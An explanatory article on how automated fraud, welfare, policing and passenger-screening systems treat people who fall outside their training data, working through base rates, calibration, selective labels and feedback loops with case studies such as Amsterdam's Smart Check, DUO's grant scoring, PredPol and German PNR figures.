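# How AI systems should treat people outside their training data who match threat or fraud criteria

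## How screening systems flag people, and what it means to be outside their data

Banks, welfare offices, border agencies and police forces screen large numbers of people to find a few, such as applicants with invented identities, claimants who hide an income, or travellers who plan an attack. Software now does much of the first sorting. It checks each person against a set of threat criteria, which may be written rules, a watchlist of names or faces, or a cut-off on a score from a statistical model. The software flags anyone who meets the criteria. The response by an official or a bank is a separate step, and can range from no action to an arrest.

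The models that produce the scores learn from training data, which consists of records of past cases and their outcomes. They work best on people who resemble those in the records, but some of the people they flag do not. An out-of-distribution person is someone whose features differ from those of the people in the training data, or whose features relate differently to their conduct. An unrepresented group is a population that is missing from the data, or so rare in it that nobody knows how often the system errs on its members.

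Suppose a woman of 40 comes to the United States as a refugee and applies for a credit card six months later. The bank's software turns her application into features: her age, the length of her credit file, the year she got her Social Security number and the number of other applicants at her address. A model combines these into a score of 0.34, meant to be the probability that the application is fraudulent. The software flags her because the bank's threshold is 0.30. The bank may then escalate, which means taking a more intrusive step, such as asking for her passport, holding the application for a week or refusing it. With a threshold of 0.40, the bank would have given her the card, but it would also have missed some fraudsters whom the lower threshold catches.

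### How often a flag is right

For example, an agency might screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000 (the base rate) is a real threat. Its system detects 90% of the real threats and flags 1% of the innocent people. A confusion matrix shows how many people in each group the system flagged and how many it did not.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
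| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

This table gives two error rates that are easily confused. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags (9,999 of 999,900, or 1%). The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are innocent (9,999 of 10,089, or about 99%). A vendor can truthfully advertise the 1% figure, but an officer dealing with a flagged traveller needs the 99% figure, which means that only about 1 flag in 112 is right.

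Even without a malfunction, the system flags far more innocent people than threats, because the innocent outnumber the threats by 9,999 to 1 and it wrongly flags 1% of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), does the same calculation for a virus test that is right 80% of the time when 1 person in 1,000 is infected. A positive result then means a 0.4% chance of infection. Stefan Axelsson made the same point about software that detects network intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reported that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100, so the 1% in the example is not pessimistic.

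The calculation is shorter with the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 0.90/0.01, or 90. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it, so 1 to 9,999 becomes 90 to 9,999. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 9,999, which at 90% detection means a false positive rate of 0.009%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to the tools that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. With a re-arrest rate of 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right. Published studies suggest that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. At 6, roughly one flag in six is right. Fifty per cent is only a benchmark, and a much weaker flag may be enough to justify a second look at a passport.

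Suppose 50,000 of the million people belong to a group whose members are threats exactly as often as everybody else, but the system flags 4% of the innocent ones. On average, it catches 4.5 of the group's 5 real threats and falsely flags about 2,000 people, so about 1 flag in 445 is right. The group makes up 5% of the people but receives a fifth of the false flags. The agency would not see this in its overall figures, because a false-flag rate of 4% in the group and 0.84% among everyone else still averages out at 1%.

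### Four ways of being outside the data

A system might flag one group's innocent members four times as often as another's because the first group falls outside its data. This can happen in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

The group may be missing from the training data. The refugee has no credit record in her first week in the country, so a lender's model has no credit data on her and was not trained on people in her position. The CFPB (2025), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimates that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020, and that a further 9.8% had a record but no score. Such people are hard to count. The regulator first estimated that 25.9 million had no record in 2010, then cut that figure to 13.5 million, largely because its original sample had left out people whose only records were deferred student loans, debts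 in collection or closed accounts.

Other groups are present in the training data but rare. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines software that marks students' answers, which tends to serve students badly if they write excellent answers while still learning English. These students account for less than 1% of the responses in the paper's dataset. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all examples, so each group's error counts in proportion to the group's size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, halving its error rate from 40% to 20% improves the average by only 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the error rate for everyone else by a quarter of a point improves the average more. Rarity also makes the harm harder to detect in testing. If the test data include 50 innocent members of a group whose true false positive rate is 4%, there is a 13% chance that the test will show no false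 flags among them.

More data of the same sort will not necessarily help when a feature means something different for one group than for another. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a mosquito bite, which is a nuisance on a European holiday but a possible sign of malaria in some African regions. Many signs used to detect fraud also differ in meaning between groups. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes criminals who combine real and invented details into a person who does not exist, build up that person's credit, borrow to the limit and vanish. Its warning signs include a credit file too short for the applicant's age, a Social Security number issued after 2011, several applicants at one address, and the use of secured credit (backed by a deposit, for example) to build a credit history. A refugee who shares a house with relatives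 and is trying to build credit may well show all four.

The Federal Reserve warns that checking only the length of the credit file could shut out immigrants and people who have recently left poverty or prison, and it recommends combining several characteristics. This is sound advice, but a newcomer can match all of those characteristics just because she arrived recently, so a fourth match adds much less evidence against her than it would against a long-settled applicant.

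When a system flags people by counting matches, a modest difference in ordinary behaviour can greatly increase how often innocent people are flagged. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. The system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. Innocent people average 5, and in a city of a million of them, about 226 reach 15. Suppose that one group's way of life doubles the chance of each match to 1%. Its innocent members then average 10 matches, and by the same formula about 8% of them are flagged, compared with about 0.02% of other innocent people. The model is simplified, since it treats the indicators as independent.

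The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. When a borrower with an invented identity stops paying, the lender often books the loss as an ordinary bad debt, as the Federal Reserve notes, because the account looks like that of a real customer who ran out of money. A model trained on those records would learn that people with short credit histories often default, and would rate honest newcomers as riskier because of borrowers who never existed. Many other outcomes are missing altogether. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) point out that a lender sees whether an applicant repays or defaults only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it also affects fraud data, where outcomes are known only for the people someone chose to investigate. If a lender assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted,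 its data will seem to confirm its old refusals.

### What a score leaves out

A risk score usually doesn't warn that a person is outside the system's training data. The reason involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much one learns, as with a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the second kind with a model trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It works on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would improve it.

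A fraud score of 0.34 may rest on thousands of similar applicants, about a third of whom turned out to be fraudsters, or it may be an extrapolation from people who have little in common with the applicant. The score alone does not distinguish these cases. A model's confidence can also stay high on inputs unlike anything in its training data, so confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar people. When a group is absent from the data or rare in it, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that better data would reduce it. Wrongly recorded outcomes are a worse problem, because more records with the same mistake make the model more confident in it.

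According to *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), a person's risk, as a model estimates it, is the rate of the event among people with the same values on the chosen predictors. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of predictors, and two different estimates for the same person can both be correct. For example, fraud might account for a third of applications from 40-year-olds with six-month credit files, but less than 1% of applications from those in that group whom the government admitted as refugees seven months ago.

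The usual way to test whether probabilities deserve trust is to check their calibration, or how well they match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the standard example, in which it rains on 60% of the days forecast to have a 60% chance of rain. Calibration is worth having, but it is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A border system that gave every traveller in the earlier example a score of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The guarantee also holds only on average over the whole population. The invented figures below show how many people at each score turned out to be fraudsters.

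| Score | Everyone | Majority | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 990 of 9,500 (10.4%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 50% | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 490 of 900 (54.4%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The scores are exactly right for the population as a whole but overstate the small group's risk fivefold. An auditor who looked only at the first column of results would pass the model. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) remark in *Unequal Uncertainty* that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone within groups.

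One response is to require calibration in many groups at once, a condition that *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as multicalibration. This would catch the fault in the table. However, someone must be able to identify the group in the data, and the data must include enough of its members with trustworthy outcomes. An unrepresented group has too few such members. Rescaling everyone's scores does not help either. Pollanen proves that a rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at each corresponding cut-off unchanged, so the system flags the same people and the same share of flags are wrong.

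### Why not exempt the unfamiliar?

A flag on an unfamiliar person is thus weak evidence. In the group of 50,000, it raises the chance that someone is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 445. One could decide that this is too low to act on, and either exempt the whole group from flags or have the system abstain from judging its members and let them through. Some people would accept missing the 4 or 5 threats the system would have caught in order to spare about 2,000 innocent people.

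The calculation holds only if threats don't move into the exempt group. If half of the other 95 learned to pass as members, the group would contain about 52 of the 100 threats in the population. Fraudsters do adapt this way. The Federal Reserve reports that they work out the amount below which a bank settles disputes without investigating, then dispute charges just under it. It also cites an industry study in which models built to catch ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants whose identities were probably made up.

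The strength of this objection depends on how easily an outsider can join the group. Official refugee status is presumably hard to fake, at least where the bank can check it with the government. A short credit file is very easy to fake. A credit bureau opens a file for an invented person as soon as somebody applies for credit in that name, even if the lender refuses, and in 2019 a stolen Social Security number could cost as little as a dollar. If a bank stopped checking applicants with short files, it would no longer flag the refugee, but fraudsters could also avoid the checks by creating short files.

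## Learning whom to suspect from past investigations: fraud models and predictive policing

A bank or welfare office that wants to know how often people with thin records commit fraud usually checks its own files. Those files have a problem called selective labels. Officials use hunches, rules or an older model to decide whom to investigate, and investigators record outcomes only for those people. A model trained on these outcomes therefore learns how officials chose suspects as well as what the suspects did.

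Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 benefit claimants, 50 of whom have made a serious error on their forms. Caseworkers readily investigate group A, but investigate members of group B only when their documents plainly contradict each other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real errors | 50 | 50 |
| Investigations | 100 | 40 |
| Errors found | 40 | 30 |
| Errors found per investigation | 40% | 75% |
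| Errors found per claimant | 4% | 3% |

The true rate is 5% in both groups. If a developer trains only on the investigated cases, the model will rate group B as nearly twice as risky (75% against 40%), but if the developer also counts everyone else as honest, it will rate group A as riskier (4% against 3%). So caseworkers' suspicion of a group can make it look either worse or better in the data, depending on how the developer handles the missing outcomes. Ten times as many investigations, chosen in the same way, would only give more precise estimates of the same misleading percentages.

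### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair fraud model. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an earlier scandal in which the Dutch state used risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

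The city's caseworkers already sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds these up, so that staff can see what raised a score. However, a refugee may have many addresses because the authorities have moved her between shelters. Staff can see from the model that the addresses raised her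 score, but not why she has them.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its results. The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which officials had labelled "investigation worthy". By contrast, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgment.

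The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
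| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Among applicants whose applications did not warrant an investigation, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag those who were not Dutch. But its flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. A critic could use the second row to argue that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while a defender could use the third to argue that it was unfair to Dutch ones.

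The city judged fairness by the measure in the last row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were only 1.3 times as likely to be investigated needlessly. The gap looks smaller because the measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation, and the non-Dutch group had more such people.

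### Why the measures conflict

The figures in the table also imply a base rate for each group. If 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants were innocent and flagged, and 43.88% of innocent non-Dutch applicants were flagged, then about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were innocent, which puts their base rate at about 60%. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. Both rates are far above 7%, so the tested cases must have resembled the training data more than they resembled applicants in general.

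When base rates differ, no imperfect model can match all the error rates. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *D* the share of its real cases that the model detects, *FPR* its false positive rate and *FDR* its false discovery rate. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is *FDR*/(1 − *FDR*). It is also *FPR* × (1 − *b*) divided by *D* × *b*. Setting the two equal gives:

*FPR* = *D* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *FDR*/(1 − *FDR*)

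Suppose the city adjusted its model so that, in each group, it detected half of the real cases and 36% of its flags were wrong. With base rates of 60% and 47%, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% for the non-Dutch and 25% for the Dutch. To equalise the false positive rates, the city would have to detect a smaller share of the real cases among the non-Dutch or accept that more of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong.

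A more accurate model can narrow the gaps in several error rates at once, and a perfect one would close them because it would make no errors. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, with a reduction on one measure always causing an increase on another. But even a perfect model would flag 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch, so the gap in the share of people flagged would remain.

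The argument also depends on the base rates being accurate, but they rest on officials' judgments about whose application was a problem. Officials may have been more willing to label a foreigner's application worth investigating. Or they may have treated foreigners like group B in the earlier example, investigating them only on strong evidence and so finding errors more often. The second explanation fits the city's test of its own caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. A model trained on their cases could then have been biased in the opposite direction to the caseworkers. Nobody has shown that this happened, and both explanations could be partly true.

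### Reweighting and the pilot

To remedy this, the city used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training. Among the cases that officials had labelled investigation worthy, the developers gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse among the remaining cases.

For example, suppose the data include 50 Western applicants, 20 of them investigation-worthy, and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of them investigation-worthy. The standard recipe counts each investigation-worthy Western applicant as 1.25 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western applicant as 0.83. Each group then has the equivalent of 25 investigation-worthy cases, so nationality no longer predicts the label. The procedure treats the recorded difference between the groups as something the model should not learn, but it adds no information about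 people whom nobody investigated.

In testing, this worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other people, and that gap grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model balanced for migrants as a whole could still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that the more narrowly a group is defined, the harder the unfairness is to notice.

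The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often. The city stopped the pilot that November and, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the tool as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy among its advantages.

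It isn't clear why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports calls the deterioration in the model's performance difficult to attribute. Chance may have played some part, because the pilot covered only 1,600 applications. Suppose, to match the reported 22% difference, that the model wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men. A gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. A city could run a careful pilot and still not know whether its model was biased, even for groups as large as men and women. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the same pilot would have included about 16 people.

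### A threshold from the wrong population

A more likely explanation for the excess of flags is that Smart Check learned its scores from data in which at least half the cases were investigation worthy, and the city then applied them to people among whom such cases were much rarer. As the section on base rates described, evidence multiplies the odds that someone is a threat. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If the base rate in training was 50%, the starting odds were even, so the evidence in the applicant's features multiplied them by 1.27.

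With a base rate of 7%, the starting odds are 7 to 93, or 0.075. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 0.096, so an applicant right at the threshold had about a 9% chance of being a case worth investigating, although her score of 0.56 looked like a better than even chance. For the threshold to mean what 0.56 meant in training, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94.

The 7% is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged. It stands in for the true share, which nobody knows because nobody investigated everyone. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% when it called for an end to the experiment. With that figure, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%.

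The calculation also assumes that features have the same distribution within each class in both populations, so that innocent people in the training data look like innocent people in general. That is doubtful here, because the innocent people in the training data had all seemed suspicious enough for someone to investigate. The correction can reduce the number of flags, and Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have solved that part of the problem, but it can't fix errors in how the model scores one group's features.

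### Rules that nobody learned from data

A hand-written rule can produce much the same result as a trained model. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO scored more than 350,000 students to decide whom to check for grant fraud. Students who lived away from their parents qualified for a grant, and some falsely claimed to have moved out.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score worked. The agency assigned points for the student's age and distance from the parental home, sometimes added points for discrepancies in the student's registered age and time away, and multiplied the total by a factor for the type of education. An 18-year-old living 1.5 km from her parents started with 95 points. At the lowest levels of vocational education, the factor was 1.2, so she scored 114, or "very high" risk.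 At university, where the factor was 0.8, she would have scored 76, or "high". A 22-year-old university student living 30 km away scored 16, or "very low".

This has some logic, since a student can more easily fake a move to an address round the corner. But students with a non-European migration background were more likely to attend vocational education and to live near their parents. The auditors grouped students by the three characteristics, without using data on their origins, and compared the groups with national statistics. In the group that the rule treated most harshly, it rated 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of the group had a non-European migration background. In the group it treated most leniently, which consisted entirely of university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024 and announced €61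 million in compensation.

The audit compared how often the rule rated students as high risk, but didn't measure how often those ratings were wrong. The data would hardly have allowed it, because only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years studied, or about 1%, had a recorded outcome from a manual review. Those students were also far from a random sample, because analysts had used the risk categories to help choose whom to investigate.

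DUO also could not score 34,050 students in 2014, for reasons such as missing data on how far they lived from their parents. It gave them a score of zero, meaning "unknown", and a low priority for checks. That spared them needless investigations, but DUO also learned little about how many of them were cheating, so it could not tell from its data whether effectively exempting them was safe.

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows how a feature can single out newcomers more directly. Lighthouse Reports found that the model ranked recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch. A person who arrived last year will usually speak worse Dutch than a lifelong resident, whether or not she is honest. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) notes that the reporters could measure how much a single feature, such as being a parent, changed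 someone's score. In many other places, the public doesn't know which features a system uses. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

### Patrols that create their own records

Police software can have a similar problem with places. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and the software uses those records to decide where they should patrol next. PredPol, one of the best-known products (its maker became Geolitica in 2021), borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time *t* as:

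λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate. Each past incident, at time *t*ᵢ, raises the estimate by an amount set by θ, and the increase fades at a rate set by ω. The only inputs are recorded incidents, so unrecorded crimes don't affect the estimate.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what this would mean for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations than elsewhere.

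Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra incidents back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and the rest kept growing.

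Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016). She wrote that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that research suggests most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provide an independent check on police records, which is usually unavailable for other crimes. This is a fair defence of the method, but the Oakland result measures the bias in drug records and can't be used to estimate the bias for burglary or car theft.

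*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the growing gap with a simple model. An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The share of each colour represents the department's current belief about where crime happens.

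If both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't reliably reflect the equal rates. Early luck determines the share, because a district that gets more visits also gets more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer will eventually go only to B.

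The collapse can take a very long time. In the basic model, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1, so from an even start B would hold 90% of the balls only after billions of recorded crimes. The collapse comes much sooner when crime rates differ more and old records expire. The paper's simulation used two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier district should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving all of them.

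Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols, close to the correct 57%. That result depends on residents of both districts reporting the same share of crimes. People who distrust the police or fear for their immigration status may well report less.

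Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting for this by discarding more of the crimes discovered in places that officers visit often. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each day he spends in either of two districts. If he spends 90 days in the first and 10 in the second, he will find about 9 crimes in the first and 1 in the second. Keeping each record from the first district with a probability of 10%, and each from the second with a probability of 90%, leaves an average of 0.9 crimes for each district. In simulations, this made patrols roughly proportional to the true crime rates, both in the urn model and in PredPol.

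The correction requires a record of where officers went. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) reports that only one of 38 police agencies asked for such data supplied more than a few days' worth, and even that was sparse. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in every district, and it can adjust only the records of places they visit. In one of the paper's Oakland comparisons, a neighbourhood had 7 recorded drug incidents against 609 in the busiest district, although its estimated drug use was about two-thirds as high. On the first day of that simulation, the officer has about a 1% chance of going there. If he never goes and residents report nothing, the neighbourhood will continue to look nearly free of drugs.

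If fraud investigators never look at anyone from an unrepresented group, the model has no basis for classifying people in that group as honest or dishonest. To give it one, officials would also have to investigate some people at random.

### From places to people

Some police systems score individuals. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list", which used arrest data and geographic location to forecast who might be involved in violence. Arrests depend partly on where the police were, so a list based on them applies the selective labels of past patrols to individuals. It can also miss a dangerous person who has just arrived in the city, because he has no local arrests.

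Forecasts of where crime will happen have been easier to check. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than half a percent, matched a later report of a crime of the predicted type. The reporters looked only at predictions for places the police did not patrol, so patrols there can't have prevented the predicted crimes.

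The comparison is a little harsh, though. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in that period. Even a perfect forecaster could have matched at most 1.4% of 23,631 predictions to crimes, counting one prediction for each crime. The software may still have done better than chance, and a department might reasonably use a weak forecast to choose between two streets for a routine patrol. But a forecast that comes true less than once in 200 times is almost no evidence against any particular person on the street, and an officer who treats it as grounds for suspicion is making the base-rate mistake.

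### Systems in use, and the case for them

These systems remain common. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces used some form of crime prediction, and called the practice racist. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of "supercharging racism" with tech* counts at least 33 forces, 32 of which had used predictions about places. The Hub News' *How Discriminatory Data Powers Predictive Policing Across the UK* reports that London's Metropolitan Police also has a system for individuals, the Violence Harm Assessment, which can profile people who have never committed an offence. Amnesty campaigns for a ban, and its count does not measure how often the tools are wrong.

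The news outlet 404 Media has found that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime, as Cushing and Masnick's *predictive policing* page on the website Techdirt recounted in September 2026. If the units later train a model on what officers find in those cars, they will again have outcomes only for the drivers who were stopped. Unusual finances may have an innocent explanation, such as a person keeping her savings in cash or regularly sending money abroad.

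The best argument for predictive policing is that a small number of places and people account for much of the crime. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes this point. Hot-spot policing, which sends more officers to such places, has some of the strongest evidence in criminology behind it, and the institute sees transparent forecasts of places as a natural extension. It describes the results of other applications as more mixed, and wants departments to confirm that their tools work. That is a reasonable position on where to send patrols, but it offers much less support for lists of suspects, because a model may not be able to identify the few people who commit much of the crime.

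Defenders also compare these systems with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders studied its use in Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts chose the hot spots. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says in the Pulitzer Center article that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

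They have a point, and the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. But a model that matches human performance overall may still do worse on unfamiliar people, and neither comparison tested for that. A caseworker can ask a refugee why she has had six addresses. Analysts who plan patrols from old police records, however, have the same gap in their knowledge as the software. They can learn just as little from seven recorded incidents about the rest of the drug use in that Oakland neighbourhood.

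## Matching travellers and faces against rules and watchlists

A watchlist avoids some of the problems of a model trained on old investigations, because officials name the people they want and the software only has to recognise them. But it must pick them out from millions of travellers or passers-by, and some innocent people have a name, journey or face that resembles a suspect's.

### Screening airline passengers

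Before a flight into or out of the EU, the airline sends its booking data to a national police office called a passenger information unit. These passenger name records (PNR) include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and luggage. The unit's software searches police databases for the passenger's name and documents. It also compares the booking with preset patterns that officials associate with crime, such as a long and expensive route with no obvious purpose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. Staff at the unit review each match and decide whether to pass it to the border police or customs, who may question, search or arrest the passenger.

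A false match with a database is usually a case of mistaken identity. Suppose an innocent woman has the same name as a wanted one, and both were born within the same 40-year period. The chance that they also share a date of birth is about 1 in 14,600. But officials often enter 1 January as the birthday of refugees who have no birth certificate. If both women's records have that default, the chance that their recorded dates of birth match rises to 1 in 40.

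A false match with a pattern is an error of prediction, in which the software identifies the traveller correctly but wrongly flags her journey as suspicious. She may take a long route because the short one requires a transit visa that she can't get, and pay cash because she has no bank card.

Germany publishes unusually detailed counts. The 2025 figures come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), in which the government answered questions from the Left Party. The 2024 figures come from an earlier answer, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025).

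| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after manual review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Cases passed on because of a wanted object | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Measures against wanted persons | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among those measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

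In 2025 the software produced about one case for every 716 passengers, and reviewers discarded 59% of the cases. Three-quarters of the cases they forwarded concerned objects, a category that can include stolen passports. There was one arrest for every 159 automated cases.

Some of the other 158 may have been correct matches. Many alerts ask officers to check a person or find out where she lives, not to arrest her, and some passengers book a flight but never board it. The 59% is a better guide to the number of false matches, although it includes only errors that a reviewer could spot from a desk.

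The government did not say how many of the 4,615 pattern cases remained after review, or whether any led to an arrest. In October 2025 the unit was running 83 patterns. The Federal Police had requested 53 of them, customs 27 and the Federal Criminal Police Office 3. The oldest had been running since December 2021. Without separate results for the patterns, an outsider can't tell whether they flag criminals or mostly people who travel unusually.

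A pattern that wrongly matched only 1 in 1,000 innocent passengers would flag about 177,000 of them a year, more than a hundred times the number of arrests, because real targets are so rare.

### What the Court of Justice required

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive but interpreted it narrowly. The judges noted that individual review had found at least five in six of the people flagged by automated screening in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches.

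The directive allows comparison with "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It added that opaque software might make it impossible to know why a passenger matched, which would deprive her of an effective way to challenge the result. The ruling does not clearly settle whether the ban covers a model that learns from old data once and then stays fixed. A government could argue that it doesn't, because such a model doesn't change its own criteria. But if nobody can explain the model's matches, the Court's worry about opacity applies just as much.

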